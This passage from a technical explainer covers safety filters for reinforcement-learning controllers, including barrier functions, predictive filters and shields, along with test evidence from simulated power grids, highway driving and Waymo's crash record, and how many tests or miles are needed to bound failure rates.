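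### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ measures how far a state is from the edge of the safe set. It is zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The filter limits how much of $h$ each step may use up:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\kappa$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. If a proposed action breaks this rule, the filter picks the nearest action that satisfies it.

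Suppose a small robot is 2 m from a wall and chooses a speed every 0.1 seconds. Here $h$ is the gap, and $\kappa$, the largest fraction of the gap the robot may close in one step, is 10%. The gap must be at least 1.8 m after one step, so the robot may move at most 0.2 m, or 2 m/s. If the policy proposes 3 m/s, which would shrink the gap to 1.7 m, the filter cuts the speed to 2 m/s. The limit falls to 1 m/s at a gap of 1 m and to 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m, so the robot slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the wall.

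Now suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.5 m. A reading of 2 m may mean a true gap of 1.5 m, and 10% of that is 0.15 m, so the speed limit drops to 1.5 m/s. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) adds a margin $c$ to the barrier rule to cover errors in the model, and the same term can cover the sensor:

$$h(\text{predicted}) - c \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(\text{measured})$$

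For a reading of 2 m, the condition becomes $2 - 0.1v - c \ge 1.8$, where $v$ is the speed. A margin of $c = 0.05$ m limits the speed to the required 1.5 m/s. The margin is a tenth of the sensor error because the robot may close only a tenth of the gap in each step.

If the sensor always reads 0.5 m too much, a robot without the margin hits the wall at 0.5 m/s after about 1.3 seconds. The margin prevents this collision, but it makes the robot stop about half a metre short if the sensor is accurate, and a metre short if the sensor reads 0.5 m too little.

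The example assumes that the robot can change its speed at will. At 20 m from a wall the same rule would allow 20 m/s, but the car in the driving section needs 35 m to stop from that speed. For a car, $h$ has to include the stopping distance:

$$h = d - v\rho - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $d$ is the length of clear road, $\rho$ the delay and $b$ the braking. For a walking robot or a power grid, finding a suitable $h$ is much harder and still a subject of research.

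### Predictive filters

A predictive filter searches for a safe plan at every step, so it needs no formula for the whole safe set. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use one for a small drone. In simplified form, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \|u_0 - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in X,\;\; u_i \in U,\;\; x_H \in X_{\text{term}}$$

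Here $a$ is the action the policy proposes, $f$ is the model, and $X$ and $U$ are the sets of permitted states and actions. The plan has $H$ steps and must end in $X_{\text{term}}$, a set of states in which a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The drone carries out only $u_0$, and the filter then makes a new plan.

If the model is right, once the drone has found one safe plan, a safe plan exists at every later step. After the drone carries out the first of 20 planned actions, the remaining 19 followed by one action from the backup controller make another safe plan. To cover errors in the model, the full version predicts a set of possible states at each step, and the whole set has to stay within the limits.

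The plan must cover enough time for the system to reach a safe state. In simulation, the drone's filter planned 0.4 seconds ahead, which would be too short for a car that needs three seconds to stop from 20 m/s.

A simpler version checks a single path. The filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepts the action if this brings a robot car safely to a stop within a fixed time. The car committed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Safety was fairly easy to ensure in this setting, because a stopped car was safe and the filter could test actions in the benchmark's own simulator.

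### Keeping generators in step

The rotor of a generator has an angle relative to the rest of the grid, and if it drifts too far the generator loses synchronism. Tabas and Zhang describe a single generator with two equations:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \omega_{t+1}\,\Delta t$$

$$M\omega_{t+1} = M\omega_t - (K\sin\delta_t + D\omega_t - u_t + d_t)\,\Delta t$$

- $\delta$ is the rotor angle and $\omega$ the deviation from the normal frequency.
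- $u$ is power from a controllable source such as a battery.
- $d$ is the unpredictable change in demand, net of wind and solar output.
- $M$, $D$ and $K$ describe the generator's inertia, its damping and the pull of the grid.

A generator can be within its angle and frequency limits and still have no available action that keeps it there. With an angle limit of 0.1 radians and a step of 0.05 seconds, a generator at 0.09 radians that runs 0.5 radians per second (0.08 Hz) fast may satisfy both limits. At that speed, its angle reaches 0.115 radians one step later. The battery would have to cut the excess speed to 0.2 radians per second within a single step to keep the angle within the limit, and it may not have the power to do so.

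In their main paper, Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, start from a set $S$ that excludes such states. A simple linear controller $\pi_0$ can keep the system inside $S$ for any change in demand up to a stated size. In state $x$, the safe actions are then

$$\Omega(x) = \{u \in U : x_{t+1} \in S \text{ for every possible } d\}$$

In a linear model these actions form a region with flat sides. Finding the nearest point of this region at every step would take time, so Tabas and Zhang use a formula that stretches or shrinks the neural network's output to fit. The network produces a list $v$ of numbers between −1 and 1, and the action is

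$$u = \pi_0(x) + \frac{\|v\|_\infty}{r(v)}\,v$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest number in $v$. The safe region is first shifted so that the command of $\pi_0$ lies at zero, and $r(v)$ is the factor by which it would have to grow or shrink to have $v$ on its edge.

Suppose a single battery can safely supply anything from −2 to 6 MW (negative means charging) and $\pi_0$ would supply 1 MW. Network outputs of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 then become −2, −0.5, 3.5 and 6 MW. Every network output gives a different safe action.

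Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a simulated 9-bus network with three generators, three controllable sources and three uncertain loads. The policy kept every rotor within 0.1 radians throughout training, and it cost less to run than $\pi_0$ alone. A policy trained with a penalty exceeded the limit at first, then stayed within it, but exceeded it again in testing.

The simulation used the same linear equations and the same bounds on demand as the filter, so its success is better evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the filter would work on a real grid. The simplified power-flow equations leave out voltage, so they could not have represented the overvoltages that spread the Iberian blackout. Losing a line would also change the equations, so the guarantee does not cover the N-1 criterion. Tabas and Zhang leave such changes to future work.

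### When the model or the sensors are wrong

If a new pump filled the water tank at 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres would bring the level to 102 in three seconds. The shield would approve this because its model limits the flow to 2 litres a second. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof covers only systems that behave as the model allows, so its guarantee would not apply to the new pump.

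To bound their model's error, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the drone's predicted and actual movements. In their units, the largest error was 0.02 in the detailed simulation and 0.127 on the real drone. Because the real data had many outliers, they set the filter's bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. This kept the filter from becoming too cautious, but the mathematical guarantee does not apply to steps with larger errors, such as the 0.127 they measured.

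Learned filters introduce their own errors. Oh and colleagues also tried a filter in which a neural network estimated whether each state was safe. Training with this filter led to fewer violations than training without one, but some still occurred. *FAITH* (2026) also trains a neural network as its filter, and states that the guarantee for the ideal filter does not carry over to the approximation. Kushwaha and Biron's *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2026) lists the validity of learned certificates in unfamiliar conditions as an open problem.

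Sensor errors often vary with light, distance and speed, so a fixed allowance may be too small at some times and needlessly large at others. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) built a bound on measurement error into a barrier filter and tested it on a Segway that used a stereo camera. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes weaknesses in several other designs. One has fixed settings that do not adapt when the error grows. Another guarantees only an enlarged version of the safe set once the error passes a certain size. For a robot approaching a wall, the limit would then lie beyond the wall. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves safety for the true state using only the estimated one, but it requires a known bound on the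 estimation error.

### When the action comes too late

An action that was safe when the sensor took its reading can be unsafe by the time the machine carries it out. If the robot's distance reading of 2 m is 0.2 seconds old and the robot has been closing the gap at 2 m/s, the true gap is only 1.6 m and the speed limit should be 1.6 m/s.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends shields to handle delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator. Such a shield has to account for every state the car could have reached since the last observation. A longer delay means more possible states and fewer actions that are safe in all of them.

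Some policies send several actions at once, and these can go out of date before the machine carries them out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes giving each batch an expiry time. Once that time passes, the machine withholds the actions unless the filter approves them again, and a backup controller takes over during the interruption.

The filter's calculation also takes time. In the drone simulation, a training step took 2.3 milliseconds without the filter and between 11.6 and 14.6 milliseconds with it. This was acceptable for a drone that acted every 20 milliseconds. On a grid, Tabas and Zhang's controller acts every 50 milliseconds, which is too slow for protection relays that trip within 20 milliseconds.

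### When no safe action exists

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, which closes the gap by 0.1 m per step. At a gap of 2 m the robot may now approach at no more than 1 m/s, and at 1 m it must stop. At 0.5 m the gap may shrink by only 0.05 m per step, so the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s. If it cannot reverse, no action satisfies the rule, so the filter's calculation has no solution.

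A designer can avoid this by building the safe set around what the backup controller can do, as in the predictive filter and in Tabas and Zhang's set $S$. The guarantee then holds only while the person moves within an assumed limit. If the person exceeds that limit, the robot still needs a command. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter that searches for a safe action near the proposed one for a fixed number of steps. If it finds none, it uses a learned backup policy. This policy may do better than a filter that stops working, but it comes with no proof of safety.

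Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened their limits instead. Their filter could exceed a limit, with a large penalty in its calculation, so it always found a solution. This helped the drone fly, but the limits were no longer hard constraints. About 0.22% of training steps violated a constraint, which at 50 steps a second is one violation every nine seconds on average. The final simulated tests, which began only from states that the filter had certified as safe, had no violations.

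A filter can also choose a safe action that keeps the machine from reaching its goal. If a robot's goal lies directly behind a pillar, the closest safe alternative to driving forwards may be to stop, and the robot may stay there forever. Kushwaha and Biron list this *deadlock*, and calculations that have no solution, as open problems of barrier filters.

### When the filter is too cautious

A filter that relies on a single backup manoeuvre rejects every action after which that manoeuvre would fail. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, an obstacle is 30 m ahead and the next lane is empty. Even if the policy is already changing lanes safely, a filter whose only backup is to brake in the current lane will intervene, because the car needs 35 m to stop.

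*Policy Library CBF* (2026) proposes checking several backup manoeuvres as well as the path the policy would follow. If the policy's path is safe, the filter leaves its action unchanged. The method needs a good prediction of what the policy will do next, and it checks only a limited period. An action that leads to a situation with no safe way out just after that period could still pass.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the policy's action unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions with the same safety guarantee. Counting interventions alone would be misleading, because a broken filter that never intervened would score best.

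Wide safety margins also make a filter cautious. Allowing for larger changes in demand would shrink Tabas and Zhang's safe set, and a large enough allowance would leave it empty. Cano Córdoba also tests probabilistic shields, which can permit an action whose risk is small. Althoff and colleagues made the same compromise for robots in crowds.

### Filtering during training or only in use

The simplest approach is to train the policy without a filter and add one afterwards. Training must then take place where violations do no harm, and the policy learns to control a system that behaves differently from the filtered one. It may keep choosing actions that would cross a limit, which the filter then has to correct. These rapid, jerky corrections are called *chattering*, and on a robot they could wear out the gears that the filter is meant to protect.

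Filtering during training lets the policy learn to control the filtered system. A theorem by Oh and colleagues shows that this need not reduce the reward the policy eventually earns. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. With such a filter, an algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary problem finds the best safe policy in the filtered one. Practical filters usually block some safe actions, and the theorem does not cover the reward lost that way.

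Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the two approaches with a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. The path went slightly outside the permitted area, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking the limits. Training with the filter also penalised each correction by a weight times its squared size, and started each episode in a state that the filter could keep safe. The maximum reward was 250.

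| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter | Training steps with a violation | Jerkiness of commands with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% | 3.8 |
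| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% | 3.0 |

Filtering almost eliminated violations during training. Its effect on the final reward was small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 14 for most of the policies.

The third column shows how much a policy can come to depend on its filter. With a correction weight of 0.1, the reward fell from 213 to 11 when the researchers removed the filter. During training, the filter replaced the policy's dangerous actions before they could do any damage, so the policy learned little about avoiding them.

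Action projection makes this worse because it can correct different proposals to the same action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls *action aliasing*. In the voltage example, the policy proposed two increases of 0.02, and the filter changed them to 0.011 and 0.017. A more dangerous proposal of 0.029 and 0.023 leads to the same corrected action and earns the same reward, so the reward gives the policy no reason to prefer the first. A penalty on the squared correction does, because the second proposal needs a correction twice as large and its penalty is therefore four times as high.

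With a correction weight of 10, the drone's policy earned the same reward with and without the filter. A weight of 100 made the commands a little smoother but lowered the reward. The weight therefore needs some tuning, as any penalty does, but here a poor choice reduces performance while the filter still enforces the limits.

The learning algorithm also has to match each result with the right action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the estimate of an action's value on the action the machine carried out. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' algorithm instead records the proposed action and treats the filter as part of the environment. This also matches actions with results consistently, because the algorithm learns what happens when it proposes an action to the filtered system.

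A policy that never encounters unsafe situations may also forget which situations are unsafe. *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and near-unsafe experiences in memory and uses them to train the filter, while the policy learns the task from new data. The method therefore needs some violations to learn from, preferably in a simulator.

Filtering made each training step in the drone simulation about five times slower, but the policy needed far fewer steps and reached 80% of its final reward about ten times faster than one trained without the filter or a penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which trains a policy for a drifting car, the filter corrected the steering heavily at first and less as training went on. Some early episodes still ended because the car strayed too far from its path.

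Filtering during training raised the reward more on the real drone than in simulation. A policy trained with a filter and a correction weight of 1 earned 316, 20% more than the 264 earned by a policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. A policy trained with only a violation penalty of 1 earned 312, so most of this gain did not require a filter during training. All three flew with the filter on after training in a simulator with added noise and varied physics. In that simulator, violations occurred in 6% of training steps with the filter, 14% with only the penalty and 48% with neither. The filter was much less effective there than in the cleaner simulation, where the system varied less and the filter had nearly eliminated violations.

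When the researchers removed the filter in simulation, every drone policy violated the constraints, including those that had kept their full reward. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise advise leaving on a shield that corrects actions after training, even if the policy was penalized for each unsafe action it proposed, because nothing guarantees that it has stopped proposing them.

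## What have tests shown, and how much can tests prove?

If a controller passes every test, its failure rate may be zero or just too low to have shown up yet. The number of tests limits how high the rate could still be, and that limit is a good starting point for judging any test of a grid or driving controller.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

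$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above the bound, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

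If failures do occur, the 3 becomes a larger number. It is about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that each one adds new information. A thousand runs of the same scenario in a simulator without randomness count as one trial.

### Learning to run a simulated grid

In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with transmission system operators, including the French operator RTE, to design 39 grid control tasks. The tasks run on RTE's simulator Grid2Op, which advances in five-minute steps (*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A learned controller has to keep a network running for a month. In most tasks it switches lines and regroups the connections inside substations, and in the others it changes the output of power plants. The run ends early if demand exceeds supply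 or part of the network is cut off. The score is the average share of the month that the network keeps running.

The table gives the scores for the standard algorithm PPO on the easiest version of four switching tasks. In the middle column, the controller acts only when a line is above 95% of its capacity. In the last column, a fixed rule also restores the original connections once the danger has passed.

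| Network | PPO alone | Acts only above 95% | Also restores connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, random line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, random line failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The small network is nearly solved, but on the larger ones the best of these controllers lasted about eight days on average. More training might help, since the researchers stopped every run after 48 hours of computing.

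Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues also trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on the small network, with limits on lost supply and overloaded lines. It controlled the network poorly and exceeded the overload limit by more than the unconstrained versions did. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task harder to learn.

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divided the same kind of network among several learned controllers, as real grids divide control between regions. The trained policies were tested on two years of simulated data. On the 14-substation network, the best policy kept the network running for 79% of an episode on average, compared with 18% for doing nothing. The best constrained policy managed 19%. Its violation costs were low, but a network that collapses early has little time to accumulate overloads, so these costs have to be interpreted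 alongside survival time.

Adjusting generation proved easier than switching. On the simulated 118-substation network, a single PPO controller kept the grid running for 67% of a week on average, compared with 29% for doing nothing and 34% for a simple rule that reconnects lines. Even with the controller, the grid often collapsed within days.

Both benchmarks leave out much of what caused the blackouts described earlier. Random line failures test only some of the losses that the N-1 criterion covers, and Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues want future versions to test all of them. The simulator also omits fast transients and detailed protection equipment. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of the last link to France, so the whole collapse would happen between two of the simulator's steps.

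### A stress test with 20 episodes

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) added a safety filter to a learned controller on Grid2Op. The filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the filter rejects the action and does nothing instead. Malik ran 20 stress-test episodes, disconnecting a line at the start of each. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours of simulated time.

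| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The two-level policy, which chooses from a short list of switching actions, survived all 20 episodes. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per episode. The policy did much better than the ordinary policy in this test, but 20 episodes are too few to show that failures are rare.

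The middle row also contradicts the paper's description of the filter as enforcing safety whatever the policy does. With the filter on, the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its limit on average. Replacing an action with doing nothing is safe only if the grid is already safe, which it may not be after a line failure.

On a larger grid, all four versions survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a filter. That policy's peak loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the two-level policy with a filter. The test was too easy to show whether the filter prevents collapses.

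### A strong controller that did not learn

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much higher success rate on a 118-bus network. The controller completed 189 of 208 simulated weeks in the final test of the AI4RealNet competition, while an opponent built into the simulator disconnected lines without warning.

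The controller generates candidate actions with standard power-flow calculations, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost, without using a learned decision rule. The researchers tried adding learned components to propose or rank actions and detected no benefit. A learned policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. They limit this conclusion to the models they tried. The competition also used different scenarios from MARL2Grid-TR, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a learned controller should have to beat a method like this before anyone accepts extra risk to use it.

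Even this controller lost the network in 19 of 208 weeks, or about one in 11. The opponent attacked far more often than lines fail in most real grids, so this rate doesn't predict how often the controller would lose a real grid.

Part of the success came from a quirk of the competition. The opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of that region's attackable lines is already out of service, so the controller disconnects one such line in each region. Over 764 practice runs, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. Disconnecting a line would not stop a storm from hitting the region, and it uses up the spare capacity that the N-1 criterion protects. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found and reported the quirk, but a learning algorithm could exploit a similar one without anyone noticing.

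### A real operator's network model

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing on a real grid in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. They tested a learned voltage controller on ISO New England's own detailed network model. Some of them worked at ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in six US states. The model had about 1,200 buses after nodes joined only by switches were merged.

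The researchers trained the controller on 20 selected failures of one or two elements, then tested it on ten new ones in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltage in a single step every time. If the scenarios were 5,000 independent trials, the upper bound on the controller's failure rate would be 0.06%. But they contained only ten different failures, so they amount to ten trials of how many kinds of failure the controller can handle, and the upper bound is 26%. That bound also assumes the ten were chosen at random, but the researchers picked them for their variety and difficulty.

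In a separate test on smaller networks, the researchers trained controllers on models whose line impedances were wrong by up to 20%, then tested them with the correct values. The controllers still corrected the voltages, though power losses were somewhat higher in some cases. This is encouraging because every operator's model contains such errors. However, varying the impedances does not reveal other kinds of error, such as a relay missing from the model.

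All these tests took place offline, and the published evidence for transmission grids comes from simulation. None of the grid studies reports a learned controller acting on a live transmission grid without a human in between. Shi, Zhang and colleagues described practical use as "nascent" in 2024, and Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues wrote in 2026 that agents trained on their benchmark were not directly deployable. An operator could be running an unpublished trial.

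Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues suggest *shadow mode* as a step towards real use. The controller receives live data and proposes actions, but operators do not carry them out. This can expose bad suggestions without risk, though it cannot show how the grid would have responded to the proposed actions.

### Highway driving in simulation

On simulated roads, researchers have come closer to eliminating collisions. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained a policy to choose among speeding up, slowing down, keeping the same speed and changing lanes. A filter based on safe following distances rejects unsafe choices, and another network then proposes a replacement from a shorter list. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision. In the "forced" scenes, nearby cars sometimes cut in at close range.

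| Scene | Filtered policy, training | Filtered policy, in use | Lagrangian method, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Two lanes, forced | 100% | 92.9% | 37.9% |
| Joining the highway | 100% | 100% | 57.1% |
| Joining, forced | 100% | 95.4% | 48.7% |
| Leaving the highway | 100% | 100% | 40.0% |
| Leaving, forced | 100% | 92.7% | 64.2% |

The filter helped, especially during training, when an ordinary learning algorithm collided in almost every episode. But a policy trained without collisions could still collide in use. On a three-lane road, the finished policy had no collisions in normal traffic but collided in 13.4% of episodes with forced lane changes. A car that cuts in can leave a gap already too short for a following-distance rule to help.

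The result of zero collisions in normal three-lane traffic comes from 1,000 episodes of at most 40 seconds each, at an average speed of 7.34 m/s. That is less than 300 km of driving, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as about one collision every 100 km. The setting was also easy for a highway. The policy's car could go no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the simulator gave it the exact position and speed of every nearby car. Several of the real crashes described earlier began when a car misjudged what was around it, and this test excludes such mistakes.

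In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a safety layer also reduced collisions without eliminating them. It cut the collision rate on a simulated highway from 11.76% to 0.34%, a 97% reduction that still leaves about one collision in 300.

### Learning without a penalty for collisions

A driving program that had to hit people to learn not to hit them could never train on real roads. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to replace learning from collisions with ratings from a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together. During training, the model rates how dangerous the situation looks in camera images that contain possible hazards. The finished policy drives without the model because it is too slow to control a car.

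In their most extreme experiment, the researchers removed the collision penalty. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not end the episode either, so the policy had to learn to avoid them from the danger ratings alone. Hitting a vehicle did end the episode, so the policy lost all later reward.

On unfamiliar routes, the policy completed 50% of its trips without the penalty and 57% with it, averaging 0.20 collisions per route in both cases. Removing the penalty therefore made little difference to the finished policy, which suggests that the policy learned something about safety from the danger ratings.

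Training was still unsafe. The policy hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists an average of about 476 times per training run. Two other methods had 556 and 608 such collisions, but the advantage is uncertain because each method had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs. At the end of training, 27% of episodes still included at least one such collision. The method reduces the need to label collisions as bad, but training has to stay in a simulator because the car still drives into people while it learns.

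### Waymo's driver and its validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis provide by far the largest record of a partly learned controller on public roads. Most of what is known about their software comes from the company itself. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the company trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where another model called the Critic evaluates it. On the road, a separate validation layer checks every trajectory the driving model proposes.

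Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. This makes it a safety filter, as defined in the previous section. However, the layer is also an AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it can make mistakes. Neither account gives the share of trajectories the layer rejects or the share of dangerous ones it misses. The school bus recall shows that the vehicles can still make illegal manoeuvres.

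Waymo also has a commercial reason to present this design as necessary. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with its long head start.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

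Waymo calculated the comparison, and it raised the rate for human drivers because people do not report every minor crash to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the correction as 32%. Without it, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

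Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the comparison is between new cars full of sensors and an average human-driven fleet with many old cars and distracted drivers. Part of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from automatic emergency braking, which human-driven cars can also have. The crash record supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on these streets. However, it does not show how safe the learned driving model would be alone, because it covers the whole system, including the maps, sensors and validation layer.

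### How many miles are enough?

Waymo's 271 million miles are enough to draw a conclusion about serious injuries. Infobae reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, and Clubic gives the difference as 55 crashes. Together, these figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With three crashes observed, the upper bound on the expected number is 7.8, or 13% of 58. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, although an error in the human figure would change its size.

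Deaths are much rarer. In recent years, roughly 1.2 people have died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than this, a company would need

$$\frac{3}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need 273 million. Waymo's total lies between the two figures, so even a record with no deaths would only just reach the national average.

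The record includes at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another driver hit and killed the rider and then fled. If this is the only death in the 271 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 4.7 divided by that distance, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo would need about 395 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to lower the bound to 1.2.

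Nothing in that account suggests that Waymo's software caused the death. A count of deaths caused by the software could reasonably leave it out, but the human figure should then also leave out deaths that a driver did not cause. The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's analysis covers only city streets. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

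Showing that cars are *much* safer takes far longer. To establish a 95% reduction in deaths, a company would need to drive about 5 billion miles without a death, which would take Waymo 25 years at its current 50 million miles a quarter. Serious injuries provide evidence sooner, but using them to predict deaths assumes that deaths fall when injuries do. A fault that caused a few very severe crashes might hardly affect the number of injuries.

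### A new city or a software update

The total also combines places with very different amounts of evidence. The mileage figures below are from Waymo and run to March 2026. The last column gives the upper bound on each area's death rate if there had been no deaths there.

| Area | Million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 3.7 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 | 4.5 |
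| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 5.8 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 56 |

Taken alone, the Atlanta figure is compatible with a death rate more than 40 times the national average. The real rate is almost certainly far lower, but that conclusion relies on the record in other cities and holds only if Atlanta's streets, weather and drivers pose similar risks. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo did not compare its cars with human drivers in Atlanta or Mountain View, California, because the cars had driven too few miles there (Waymo, 2025).

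Results can differ between cities. Clubic reports that in the insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall, but 4% above it in Austin. New kinds of road can also bring new problems. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction zones.

Software updates raise the same difficulty. Suppose Waymo changed its software every quarter and nobody could assume that a new version was as safe as the last. Each version would drive about 50 million miles before the next replaced it. Even if no one died in those miles, the upper bound on the version's death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, five times the national average.

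Most updates change only part of the software, so earlier miles still provide some evidence about the new version's safety. Waymo says it tests each improvement in simulation before release. But a change can introduce a new fault, which miles driven before the change cannot reveal. A controller that keeps learning while in use has the same problem, because its policy changes with every update.

### Why this does not work for blackouts

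A fleet of 4,000 cars gains 4,000 car-years of experience in a year, but a continental grid gains only one grid-year because its generators are all part of a single system. If a grid has a major blackout once every 20 years on average, a new controller would have to run for 60 years without one to show that it is no worse.

No grid stays the same for 60 years. Spain's earlier decades of operation were a poor guide to how its new mix of wind and solar would behave. Combining records from many grids reduces the time needed to collect enough data, but only if the grids are alike, and even Spain and Portugal had different voltage control rules in 2025.

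Operators could count smaller events instead, such as voltage violations or single line trips. These happen often enough to measure, but the counts help only if operators know how often such events lead to a blackout. A controller might reduce small violations and still make a rare collapse more likely, for example by running more lines close to their limits.

Testing in simulation avoids this wait. Twenty years are about 1,040 weeks, so a controller that survived 3,100 simulated weeks would meet the same standard. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues needed about 84 seconds of computing per simulated week in the competition's validation phase. At that speed, 3,100 weeks would take about three days, not counting the time needed to run the simulator itself. But the result would only bound the number of collapses in the simulator. A simulator that doesn't model the relays inside power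 plants could run indefinitely without producing a blackout like the Iberian one.

### Making rare failures common

Even a good simulator produces few disasters if it copies normal conditions. Engineers therefore use *rare-event simulation*, which makes dangerous situations common and then corrects for having done so. In one version, *importance sampling*, the simulator draws conditions $x$ from a more dangerous distribution $q$ instead of the real one $p$. Each failure then counts with a weight:

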